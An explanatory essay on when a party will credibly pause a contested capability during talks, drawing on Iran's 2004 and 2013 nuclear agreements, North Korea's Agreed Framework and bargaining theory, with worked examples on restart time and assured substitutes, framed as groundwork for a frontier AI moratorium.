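# Suspending a contested capability during negotiations: when a temporary pause is credible, and what this implies for a moratorium on frontier AI

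## What is an interim suspension, and why do negotiators ask for one?

In November 2004 Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to stop all work connected with uranium enrichment while the four governments negotiated over its nuclear programme. Enrichment raises the concentration of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or explosive material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, published the text of the agreement in *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004). The agreement describes the halt as voluntary and "not a legal obligation".

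Negotiators who request an interim suspension ask one side to stop the activity that led the other side to negotiate. They ask for this at the very start of the talks, before anyone knows what the side that stops will get in return. Governments have faced this problem over uranium enrichment and nuclear tests. Proposals to halt the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise it again.

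### Suspension, freeze, moratorium, permanent limit

The holder is the party that has the contested capability, and the demander is the party that wants it stopped. In 2004 Iran was the holder and the three European governments were the demanders. When two nuclear powers both stop testing, each is both a holder and a demander.

An interim suspension temporarily stops an activity but leaves its future undecided. Under the 2004 agreement, Iran was to leave its centrifuges idle, and negotiators were to decide whether they would ever run again.

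A freeze halts growth but leaves in place what already exists, often still running. Iran accepted something close to a freeze in November 2013, in an interim agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. According to the White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Iran could go on enriching uranium to below 5%, but it could not install more centrifuges, could build new ones only to replace damaged machines, and had to convert newly enriched material into oxide so that its stock of 3.5% uranium would be no larger after six months. The deal also included a suspension, since Iran had to stop all enrichment above 5%, and a partial reversal, since it had to dilute or convert its whole stock of near-20% uranium. Real agreements tend to mix these measures, and the terms are used loosely. For example, Kerr's *Iran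 Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*, a report written at the time for the magazine Arms Control Today, calls the 2004 suspension a freeze.

A moratorium is a pause that one or more parties declare, with or without an end date. It doesn't require a treaty. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced a halt to nuclear testing while they negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

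A permanent limit settles the long-term status of the capability. The Europeans hoped the 2004 talks would end with one. Two European diplomatic sources told Kerr that only a total end to Iran's production of nuclear fuel would satisfy their governments, while Iran's foreign ministry called permanent suspension "not negotiable". An interim suspension can look the same as a permanent limit on the day it begins, since the centrifuges stop in both cases. The two differ in what each side expects to happen next, and in 2004 the two sides expected opposite things.

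### The demander's reason for asking

Talks take months or years, and if the holder keeps building during that time, the capability changes while the parties negotiate over it. According to the 2013 fact sheet, a main purpose of the interim deal was to prevent Iran from "using the cover of negotiations" to advance its programme. President Obama made the same point in remarks printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2013). Without a deal, according to the fact sheet, Iran could have started thousands of additional centrifuges, installed faster models, fuelled a reactor at Arak that could yield plutonium, and enlarged its stock of uranium enriched to 20% past the amount needed for a bomb.

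Each of those steps would have mattered even if Iran never built a weapon, because each would have changed what Iran would have if the talks failed. Bargaining theorists call what a party gets without a deal its disagreement payoff. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the idea with a house sale. The owner would accept £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so any price in between benefits both. If a second buyer then makes her a firm offer of £65,000, she will no longer accept less than that from the first. The range they can bargain over shrinks from £20,000 to £5,000, solely because her alternative has improved. A holder that keeps building during negotiations likewise keeps improving its own alternative, and so can demand more in return for a deal.

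Delay also no longer hurts such a holder. Muthoo's first principle is that the more patient party gets better terms, and a party that grows stronger each month has good reason to be patient. A pause helps the demander by keeping the holder's disagreement payoff from rising and by removing the holder's reward for stalling.

The White House also argued in its fact sheet that without an interim deal, Iran could have told the world that it was the serious party, and the coalition enforcing sanctions would have begun to break up. A demander that relies on partners may need a visible first step to keep them.

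### The holder's reason for hesitating

The same reasoning gives the holder a reason to refuse a suspension, because if building during the talks improves its terms, stopping makes them worse. The holder would give up something it has today and, at first, receive only talks about what it might get later.

Stopping also changes which side is in a hurry, because the demander already has much of what it wanted and can let the talks run on. The 2004 agreement set no end date. The 2013 agreement was to last six months and was renewable by mutual consent, according to The Iran Primer's *Geneva Deal I*. Even with that limit, waiting cost Iran money. In a fact sheet, the White House put the relief it offered at about $7 billion and the oil revenue Iran would lose to continuing sanctions over the same six months at about $30 billion. It also expected Iran's money in restricted accounts abroad to grow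 during the deal. The White House wrote the fact sheet to reassure American critics, so it had reason to stress how little Iran was getting, but a holder reading those figures would conclude that the demander could wait longer.

The holder's risk depends heavily on restart time, the time needed to restore the suspended capability to its former level. A centrifuge that stands idle and intact can resume fairly soon. Diluted uranium has to be enriched again, and the 2013 terms also required Iran to dismantle the technical connections it used to enrich above 5%. A short restart time makes a pause safer for the holder but less valuable to the demander, so the two sides will often want different kinds of pause even when both want one.

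### Breakout and the response window

The worst case for the party asking for a suspension is a breakout, in which the other side resumes the activity secretly or suddenly to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Nuclear specialists use the word more narrowly, for a state's push to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and they measure how long that would take. In 2013 the non-proliferation analyst David Albright estimated that eliminating Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% would lengthen that time from 1–1.6 months to 1.9–2.2 months.

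How much a few extra weeks matter depends on the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point when a response no longer helps. The other side can use only the part of the window that remains after it notices the breakout. The 2013 deal gave inspectors daily access to Iran's two enrichment plants, which would leave most of a two-month window for diplomacy, sanctions or force. Inspectors at a declared plant can do much less about an undeclared one. Kerr reports that in 2004 the CIA judged that inspections would probably keep Iran from using the inspected facilities for weapons, but that Iran could use the same technology at covert sites. A breakout at a covert site might go unnoticed until it was too late to respond.

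### Why a bare promise is not enough

Suppose the two sides agree that the holder will stop and the demander will give something in return. Each must now decide whether to do what it said. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the usual story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

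The table puts a suspension deal into the same form. Keeping the deal means that the holder actually stops and the demander actually gives what it promised in return. Each cell lists the holder's payoff first and the demander's second. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| | Demander keeps the deal | Demander breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
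| **Holder breaks the deal** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the demander pays, the holder gets 3 by stopping and 4 by taking the payment and carrying on in secret. If the demander does not pay, the holder gets 1 by stopping and 2 by carrying on. The holder therefore does better by carrying on in either case, and the demander likewise does better by not paying, whatever the holder does. Two parties who reason this way get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they kept the deal.

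In a variant of the model that fits many suspensions better, the holder is honest. It would gladly stop if it were sure of payment and only objects to stopping for nothing. The demander is still tempted not to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if each side knows the other's preferences, the deal still fails, because the holder foresees that the demander will not pay and so does not stop. A refusal to suspend is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions, since an honest holder would also refuse if it distrusted the payment.

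This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise never to identify him, but both know that he will have no reason to stay silent once he is free, and they may find no way to bind him to his promise. Businesses can rely on courts to enforce their agreements. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued lets a company borrow money and sign contracts, because it makes the company's promises credible. Governments seldom have a court that can hold them to a bargain over enrichment.

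In game theory, a promise or threat is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time comes, whereas in everyday speech a credible promise is one made by an honest person. Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the other side acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. A threat to fight back if attacked is easy to believe because the threatener would want to do so anyway. In Schelling's account, the hard cases are threats to do something that would hurt the threatener too. Such a threat has no effect unless its maker can show that he "would, ex post, have an incentive to carry it out".

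The United States threatened to revoke the sanctions relief it gave Iran under the 2013 agreement if Iran cheated. This threat was easy to believe because the main oil and banking sanctions had never been lifted, so carrying it out would have required little new effort. In 2004 American officials wanted the IAEA's board to adopt what one of them called a "hard trigger", with clear consequences for a violation, but the board's resolution left the consequences vague. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for discretion, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides may prefer to find a reason not to carry it out.

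Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that scholars have often misapplied the prisoner's dilemma to real negotiations. States must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt. They then face the problem of enforcing it, which is the part that resembles the dilemma. The table above takes the terms as given and doesn't show how the parties arrived at them.

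It also shows only a single round, whereas states usually meet again. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant betrayal. When each side can punish today's cheating tomorrow, keeping the deal can be in both sides' interest. Fearon accepts this but argues that if a deal will last, its terms matter more, so both sides hold out longer for better ones. Repetition also does least to prevent cheating when the fear is breakout, because a side that expects to win outright in this round won't be deterred by punishment in the next.

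### Two separate doubts

Public argument about a suspension is usually about whether the holder of the capability will really stop. There was good reason to ask this about Iran in 2004. It had agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment but carried on with some of the work, and shortly before the IAEA's board met, it asked to keep up to 20 sets of centrifuge components for research. Inspection is the natural way to address this doubt, and the board's resolution, in the copy published by the Acronym Institute, records that Iran invited the IAEA to verify the suspension from 22 November.

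The holder cannot be sure that the demander will deliver what it promised and later let the holder resume. Inspectors counting centrifuges cannot settle that. The 2004 agreement assigned no outside body to check whether the Europeans delivered; a steering committee of the parties was to hear progress reports within three months. The two sides also disagreed about resumption more than the shared text suggested. Hossein Mousavian, who led Iran's delegation to the IAEA, said on state television that Europe would support Iran's entry into the group of fuel-producing states once the suspension ended, according to The New York Sun's *Iran Agrees to Suspend A-Bomb Plans*. The European diplomats who spoke to Kerr hoped that Iran would eventually dismantle its facilities. And although the agreement called the suspension voluntary, leaving Iran legally free to resume, the board's resolution implied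 that Iran could be brought before the UN Security Council if it did.

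## Why does a party refuse to suspend a capability while talks continue?

In the 2004 agreement, Iran accepted that it would negotiate the long-term settlement with its centrifuges idle. A party may refuse a suspension that would do it little harm in itself because it expects to be in a weaker position when the other side makes its next demands.

The theory behind this refusal comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting harms both sides and there should therefore be a settlement both would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem.

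### Why one concession invites the next

Fearon models a rising state and a declining state that divide something of value again and again. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it offers generous terms today. It can't make the same offer for later years, because once it is stronger it will demand whatever its new strength allows. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its higher chance in the next period. Let c be what a war costs the declining state, and δ the weight both states put on the next period relative to this one. The declining state then does better by fighting at once whenever

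δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In this model, the states read each other's motives correctly. The declining state may be certain that its rival will never invade, but it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown.

A holder asked to suspend a capability is in much the same position as the declining state, except that suspending would itself cause the decline, so the holder can prevent it by refusing. Refusing also usually harms the holder far less than a war would, which makes c smaller and the inequality easier to satisfy. Refused suspensions should therefore be much more common than preventive wars.

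Fearon also gives a historical case closer to a suspension. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it believed he would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both governments clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have contributed, and notes that each side's private information also caused problems in the talks.

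A sensible holder may make a concession of this kind if it is small enough. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), an unpublished conference draft, models two states dividing territory. In each round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts or fights. The odds in a war depend on how much territory each held in the previous round. As long as small transfers shift those odds only slightly, war never happens. The first state takes territory in slices, each just small enough that the second would rather give it up than fight.

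In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the second state gives up a slice of c(1 − δ)² in each round. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost the second state as much as one round's possession of all the territory (c = 1), it gives up 1% of the territory every round until it has nothing left. If the territory had no effect on military strength, it would give up 10% in the first round and nothing afterwards. So a party that stands to lose future leverage resists harder in each round but, in this version, still loses far more overall.

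The slicing does not always go that far. If extra territory adds little to a state's military odds, the concessions shrink and settle at a stable division, but if it adds a lot, the weaker side loses nearly everything. The outcome of a suspension similarly depends on how steeply the holder's bargaining position falls as it gives up the capability. A country that idles a tenth of its centrifuges loses a little leverage and may well reach a point where its concessions stop.

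A total halt can differ in kind from a partial one. Fearon's peaceful result breaks down when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the other side's military odds, for example by giving its army the far bank of a river. The state that would have to yield the bank may then prefer war to any concession, even though both sides would be better off if the other state could commit not to exploit the crossing. Stopping all enrichment, when a restart would take years, looks more like yielding the bank than like making a concession that shifts the odds only slightly. This may be one reason holders who refuse a full suspension will sometimes discuss a partial one.

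### Why the demander cannot promise to stop asking

The demander could of course promise not to press its advantage. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much such a promise is worth. Party 1 expects to grow stronger, and party 2 is strong today. M₁ and M₂ are what each could secure for itself by acting alone, for example by fighting, and B is the total value at stake over time. Bargaining fails when

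δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how far power is about to shift. The right side is the surplus, the amount by which the total exceeds what the two parties could secure separately. To keep party 2 from acting today, party 1 has to offer it at least M₂. Party 1 can give party 2 everything available in the current period and promise more for later, but party 2 won't believe a promise that leaves party 1 with less than it could by then take for itself. If today's transfer and the believable part of the later transfers add up to less than M₂, party 2 acts while it can.

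When the holder of a capability suspends it, the party that demanded the suspension grows stronger. That party may sincerely promise to ask for nothing further, but this does little to reassure the holder, who will reason that a later negotiator for the other side, with the same objectives and a stronger position, would be foolish not to use it.

Powell's condition also limits the argument. In Fearon's draft, a jump of any size can lead to war if the parties are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as a fixed, one-time amount, which becomes negligible relative to the value of a long future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to lead to war. For a war that destroys a fifth of the value, that is a jump of 25 percentage points in the probability of winning. By the same reasoning, a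 holder that would lose a lot by refusing should accept a modest weakening. The theory justifies refusing large, abrupt losses of position, and a holder that cites it against every small request is probably doing so as a bargaining tactic.

Real demanders also don't control everyone whose restraint they would need. Good Authority's *Bargaining theory and the Iran deal* (2013), a commentary on the interim agreement of that November, pointed out that lifting the most serious American sanctions required Congress to act, so the agreement offered only relief that the president could grant by executive order. Washington also couldn't guarantee that Israel would refrain from attacking Iran or that Saudi Arabia would not build nuclear weapons. Similarly, Iran's leaders could not make commitments for future Iranian governments.

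### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a holder might lose. It is only an illustration, and the numbers describe no real negotiation. Two parties divide something worth 1. Under the Nash bargaining rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, each first receives what it would get without a deal, and they split the rest equally. If a is the holder's disagreement payoff and b the demander's, the holder's share is

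(1 + a − b) / 2

Suppose that while the capability is running, the holder's fallback a is 0.3 and the demander's fallback b is 0.2, which gives the holder a 0.55 share of a deal. If the holder suspends the capability and would need a long time to restart it, its fallback drops to 0.1, the demander's rises to 0.3, and the holder's share falls to 0.40. Suspending therefore leaves the holder worse off by 0.15 if the talks succeed and by 0.2, the drop in its fallback, if they fail. In either case, suppose it also loses 0.02 because it goes without the capability's ordinary service, such as reactor fuel, during the pause. If the talks have a 60% chance of success, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.19, roughly a third of the 0.55 share it could have had.

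The table shows results under different assumptions. The last column compares the holder's expected payoff with the payoff from keeping the capability running at its present level.

| During the talks the capability is | a | b | Holder's share of a deal | Change in holder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running at its present level | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| suspended and slow to restart | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.19 |
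| suspended, with half the loss of position | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.475 | −0.105 |
| suspended, with immediate restart | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| still growing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.07 |

The holder's optimism about the talks makes little difference to how much it expects to lose from a pause. With a slow restart, it would expect to lose 0.17 if it were certain the talks would succeed and 0.22 if it were certain they would fail. Reassuring the holder that a deal is close therefore addresses only a small part of the problem. Restart time matters much more. If the holder can resume at once, nobody's fallback changes and it loses only the 0.02 of service.

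The bottom row shows why the demander has a legitimate complaint. If the holder keeps building during talks, its share rises to 0.60 and the demander's falls from 0.45 to 0.40, although the holder has offered nothing in return. This also helps explain why the two sides disagree about how much the holder loses by pausing. A holder that had planned to keep growing will count the slow-restart pause as a loss of 0.26, which includes the expected gain of 0.07 that it gives up. The demander will answer that the holder was never entitled to that gain.

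The formula assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, that they are equally patient, and that the talks are equally likely to succeed whatever the holder does. The last assumption matters most, because a demander usually argues that the talks will fail without a pause.

### Easy to reverse or hard to reverse

A pause with a slow restart raises the demander's expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.48. A pause with an immediate restart leaves the demander no better off than if the capability had stayed at its present level. A quick restart therefore protects the holder but makes the pause nearly worthless to the demander, while a slow one exposes the holder.

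Even a pause that the holder could end tomorrow stops growth while it lasts, which in the example is worth 0.05 of the final division to the demander. But it doesn't give the demander time to act if the holder ends it. Good Authority described the 2013 talks as a negotiation over the lag between an Iranian decision to build a weapon and the moment Iran would have one. The United States could accept a deal if that lag was long enough for it to act. But a longer lag also leaves Iran without its old position for longer if the talks collapse, even through no fault of its own.

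The parties have some room to compromise because restoring ordinary service and achieving a breakout do not always take the same time. The 2013 terms, for example, lengthened Iran's breakout time but let it keep enriching uranium to below 5%. A demander that can detect a resumption quickly can also accept a shorter restart time. But where the same machines, running in the same way, provide both the civilian service and the strategic advantage, the holder's interest in a quick restart still conflicts with the demander's interest in a slow one.

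In the example, the holder loses 0.19 from the hard-to-reverse pause and the demander gains only 0.13. Part of the gap is the lost service, and the rest arises because the two parties together would have less to fall back on if the talks failed. The demander would therefore be willing to compensate the holder in full only if it valued something besides its bargaining position, such as a lower risk of breakout.

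### Other reasons to refuse

Delay is probably the strongest of the remaining reasons, because it can hurt the holder of the capability even when nobody breaks a promise. Fearon's 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement modelled negotiations as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give way and loses something every month without agreement. The side that loses less waits longer and gets the better deal. In one version, neither side knows how much the other is losing. If the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one and both sides discount the future by 10% a year, a side that loses 1.5 a year without a deal holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.25 holds out for about nine. The model is very simple, but these figures suggest that a modest difference in losses can greatly change how long a side holds out. Suspending the capability raises the holder's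 losses from delay and lowers the other side's.

A fixed end date weakens this objection considerably if the holder can really restart when the date comes. The objection is stronger where sanctions already make delay expensive for the holder, as they did for Iran in 2013. Good Authority noted that such pressure may also push a holder to enrich uranium faster.

Domestic politics can block a suspension that would be good for the country as a whole. Powell describes a state with two factions, one of which is in office. If winning a war would help that faction stay in office, it may choose to fight even though the country would do better by settling, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total. A government that has built its standing on a nuclear programme could refuse a pause for the same reason. But domestic politics can also help a state keep its promises. *Proliferation Persuasion*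 (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on how states bargain with nuclear technology, found that factional conflict in Tehran undermined Iran's ability to keep its promises for many years, whereas in Japan the survival of governing coalitions came to depend on remaining without nuclear weapons. Domestic opposition to a pause is therefore powerful in some countries and absent in others. Negotiators also have an incentive to exaggerate it, since claiming that their parliament would reject a proposal can strengthen their bargaining position.

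A party may refuse to pause because others who might make demands of it are watching. In his 1995 article, Fearon explains that a leader who gives way in one dispute may reveal that he has much to lose by resisting, and so invite pressure from others. Some accounts of the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam rest on this worry, and a small state may even fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue. The objection is stronger the more outsiders can infer from a single pause. A party that stops for a stated period in return for a stated concession reveals rather little. The insistence in the 2004 agreement that Iran's halt was voluntary may have served partly to limit what anyone could infer from it.

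The evidence is weakest on the loss of staff and skill. Volpe cites an argument by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery that nuclear establishments often struggle to develop the tacit knowledge (know-how learned by practice that cannot simply be written down) that enrichment and reprocessing plants require. If the people who have this knowledge left during a long pause, it would presumably be slow to rebuild. This is an inference, and it has little bearing on a suspension of a few months in which the holder keeps its staff on the payroll. In a pause of several years, the loss could matter a great deal, because it would lengthen the restart time without anyone having agreed to that.

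### How well the argument holds up

Volpe argues that more capability often does not mean a stronger bargaining position, as the discussion so far has assumed it does. A state that bargains with a nuclear programme is offering restraint in exchange for concessions, so it must convince the other side both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if it gets those concessions. Each technical step makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable. He concludes that leverage peaks when a state first acquires the technology to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel. After that, the state has to do more and more to reassure the other side, and its programme becomes harder to reverse as it matures. Volpe's cases include Japan, which used the prospect of going nuclear in its dispute with the United States over the return of Okinawa in the 1960s, and North Korea,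 which was more ready to make a credible promise in 1994 than in 2007, when it had a more advanced programme to give up.

If Volpe is right, a holder gains less from building during the talks than the Nash formula implies, because building improves its fallback but makes a deal less likely. In the worked example, building would still benefit the holder unless it cut the chance of success from 60% to below 25%, because it also improves the holder's fallback. Volpe's detailed cases all involve states bargaining with the United States, and he allows that a state with an advanced programme can still reassure the other side if it makes large sacrifices at the outset for modest rewards. His argument weakens the case for continuing to build, but it gives much less support to the claim that a holder can safely give up what it already has.

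Fearon's 1998 review of studies of trade talks and economic coordination found that fear of cheating was seldom the main obstacle. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign of it in the talks around the 1978 Bonn economic summit. Governments mostly got stuck on who should make the next concession. This suggests that a party that refuses to suspend a capability may just want better terms, and may be citing mistrust to get them.

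Fearon himself warns against reading too much into this record. Parties who expect that no deal could be enforced don't negotiate seriously, if at all, so studies of serious negotiations leave them out. These studies would therefore miss a holder who refuses the opening pause and never negotiates. Many of the studies also concern allied governments bargaining over tariffs and budgets, where nobody could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

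The holder's response to assurances can help show which of the two explanations fits a particular case. If the demander provides compensation in advance or secures the holder's right to resume, a holder who fears a broken promise should become willing to stop, while one who is waiting for a better offer will accept those assurances and keep waiting.

The 1998 model also gives demanders a reason to ask for a short pause. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the least efficient outcome, the two sides agree within a year about 63% of the time, and their average wait is one year. If leaders cared more about the future and discounted it by only 5% a year, the average wait would double. Parties also hold out longer over terms that will last, so a six-month pause should be much easier to agree than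 a permanent limit. But if the holder suspects that the six months will never end, it will bargain as though the limit were permanent.

### When it makes sense to stop first

Suppose the demander is right that a pause would improve the chance of a deal. In the worked example, a holder that can restart immediately should agree if the pause raises that chance by more than eight percentage points. This threshold is low, and a holder that refuses a pause that would exceed it needs some other reason.

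The holder should refuse a slow-restart pause, however, if the talks would have a 60% chance of success without it. Even if stopping made success certain, the holder would expect 0.38 instead of 0.45. If the demander won't talk at all until the holder stops, the holder's alternative is its fallback of 0.3, and stopping is better only if the talks that follow have more than a 73% chance of success.

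A holder loses less by pausing if continuing is itself dangerous. In his 1995 article, Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because this may avert a preventive attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. Suppose the threat of attack lowers the holder's fallback to 0.1 even while the capability runs, and leaves the demander's at 0.2. The expected loss from the slow-restart pause then drops from 0.19 to 0.05, and a small improvement in the talks' prospects would offset it. An easily reversed pause may not help such a holder much, since a rival who fears the holder's future strength will want that strength reliably reduced.

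Volpe's argument implies that stopping early is often better than stopping late, because a state that has just mastered the technology can credibly promise restraint and has less to dismantle as proof.

The holder also loses far less by stopping if the other side stops too. Its share depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, so if a and b both fall by 0.1, the share stays at 0.55. The holder then loses only the 0.02 of service and a little more if the talks fail, 0.06 in all. This is true only if both sides can restart at about the same speed. If one could resume in weeks and the other needed a year, the slower side's fallback would fall further, and it would be in the position of a holder that had stopped alone.

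## What counts as an assured substitute?

A holder that stops alone loses about 0.19 in the worked example above, so it will want something in return. The natural offer is a replacement for whatever the capability produced, such as electricity for a country that shuts down a reactor. In the example, even a perfect replacement makes up only 0.02 of the loss.

### Three things a capability gives its holder

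The 0.02 is the loss of the capability's ordinary service, such as electricity from a reactor or evidence from a nuclear test that a government's weapons work. Another 0.09 is the loss of bargaining power, and the remaining 0.08 is the loss of insurance in case the talks fail.

These proportions come from invented numbers, and a country with daily blackouts would value electricity far more. But a substitute for one of the three losses may not make up for the other two. The reactor fuel that foreign governments offered Iran could have replaced a service, but a supplier can stop shipments when relations break down, which is when the holder needs insurance. A promise not to attack gives the holder some insurance but doesn't supply any electricity.

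Anything the holder keeps after failed talks also helps it during the talks, because it improves the holder's fallback. If a substitute restores that fallback to 0.3 while the demander's stays at the improved level of 0.3, the holder gets 0.5 of any deal instead of 0.55, and loses only the service if the talks fail. Its expected loss drops from 0.19 to 0.05. A small asset that survives a breakdown can therefore be worth more to the holder than a larger one that depends on good relations.

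### What "assured" adds

Let V be what a substitute would be worth to the holder, on the same scale as the loss, and s the probability that it arrives. The holder has to decide before it knows, so the offer compensates it only if

sV ≥ 0.19

| Holder's estimate of s | V needed to cover the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |

The two parties are dividing something worth 1, so a holder that sees only a one-in-four chance of delivery would want to be promised three-quarters of it. Mistrust also makes an honest demander give up more. If it fully intends to deliver but the holder gives it even odds, it has to hand over 0.38 to compensate for a loss of 0.19. The demander will often give up less by raising s, the holder's estimate of the chance of delivery, than by raising V, the amount promised.

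If the substitute arrives only after a final agreement, s can't exceed the chance of reaching one. If that chance is 60%, even a completely reliable demander would have to offer 0.32. Late delivery also reduces V. For a holder that discounts the future by 10% a year, a substitute that arrives five years late loses about 41% of its value.

### Ways to make delivery more likely

The demander can deliver the substitute before the holder suspends the capability. This brings s close to 1, but the holder may then keep the capability running, so the parties usually exchange in steps. If both the suspension and the substitute can be divided into ten equal parts, the holder never has more than about 0.019 at risk. Oil is easy to divide because it can be delivered by the shipload, but a power station is not, since it generates nothing when half-finished.

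A third party can also hold the money. In January 1981 the Bank of England held about $8 billion of Iranian assets in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, to be released once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow. The method works only if the third party can resist pressure. In 2023 about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, and within weeks American officials said Iran would not be able to use it for the time being.

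The demander can also post collateral, which it forfeits if it breaks its word. In *Credible Commitments*, an article on how businesses support exchange by giving each other such "hostages", Williamson (1983) observed that credible commitments appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment. For example, a supplier that builds machinery useful to only one customer is exposed if the customer cancels, so it may ask the customer to put up something of value first. A holder that shuts down its reactors is similarly exposed if the demander breaks its word.

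Collateral makes a breach more expensive, which raises s, and it can also compensate the holder after a breach. If the holder would receive K when the substitute fails to arrive, the condition becomes

sV + (1 − s)K ≥ 0.19

With s at 0.5 and a substitute worth only 0.2, collateral of 0.18 makes up the difference. But the holder may look for a pretext to seize it. Williamson proposes collateral that the giver would hate to lose and the recipient has little use for. This reduces the temptation to seize it but also reduces K, so such collateral deters a breach but does little to repair one.

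An outside guarantor can promise to deliver if the demander does not. This helps to the extent that the guarantor's reasons for keeping its word differ from the demander's, so a guarantor that answers to the same parliament as the demander adds very little assurance.

The simplest way to assure a substitute is to keep a stock of it on the holder's own soil. A foreign legislature cannot cut off fuel already in the holder's tanks, so the stock insures against an interruption in supply as well as meeting current needs. It also makes it easier for the holder to leave the deal, so a demander will want to limit the size of the stock.

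### Why a strong demander's promise is hard to believe

These devices all concern delivery. A holder also has to ask what happens afterwards, particularly if it stopped under pressure. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, starts from the observation that even severe and believable threats sometimes fail. The target must also believe that complying will end the threat. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* words the message as "if you comply, I will not harm you."

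Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma. The conclusion of his later book, *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), argues that the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more severe and credible undermine its assurance that it won't punish a holder that complies. Sanctions laws, a coalition to enforce them and bombers within range all strengthen the threat against a holder that refuses, but the coercer can still use them after the holder complies. A holder that expects punishment either way has no reason to stop.

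This dilemma can arise in the same negotiation as the one Volpe found for states that bargain with a nuclear programme. Pauly's article examines the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. That case can show how the mechanism works, but not how often it determines the result.

For a substitute, this means that s depends on two things. The demander has to deliver, and then it has to refrain from using its strength to take the benefit back. If the holder gives each a 70% chance, and the two are independent, s is only 0.49.

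### North Korea's Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a deal built around a substitute. It required North Korea to stop running a five-megawatt reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, both at Yongbyon, and to stop building two larger reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) reports that the two unfinished reactors would have yielded about 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs.

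In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. These reactors are less useful for making bomb material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

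This was a generous replacement for the service. North Korea stopped work on 255 megawatts of reactors, only five megawatts of which were running, and was to get about 2,000 megawatts in return. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, quotes a consultant's estimate that the promised oil would cover 45% of the country's annual needs for that fuel.

North Korea provided most of its own insurance by keeping the ability to restart. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the deal postponed dismantlement, special inspections and the removal of spent fuel rods by at least five years. Meanwhile, the reactor and the extraction plant stood idle but intact, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in a cooling pond.

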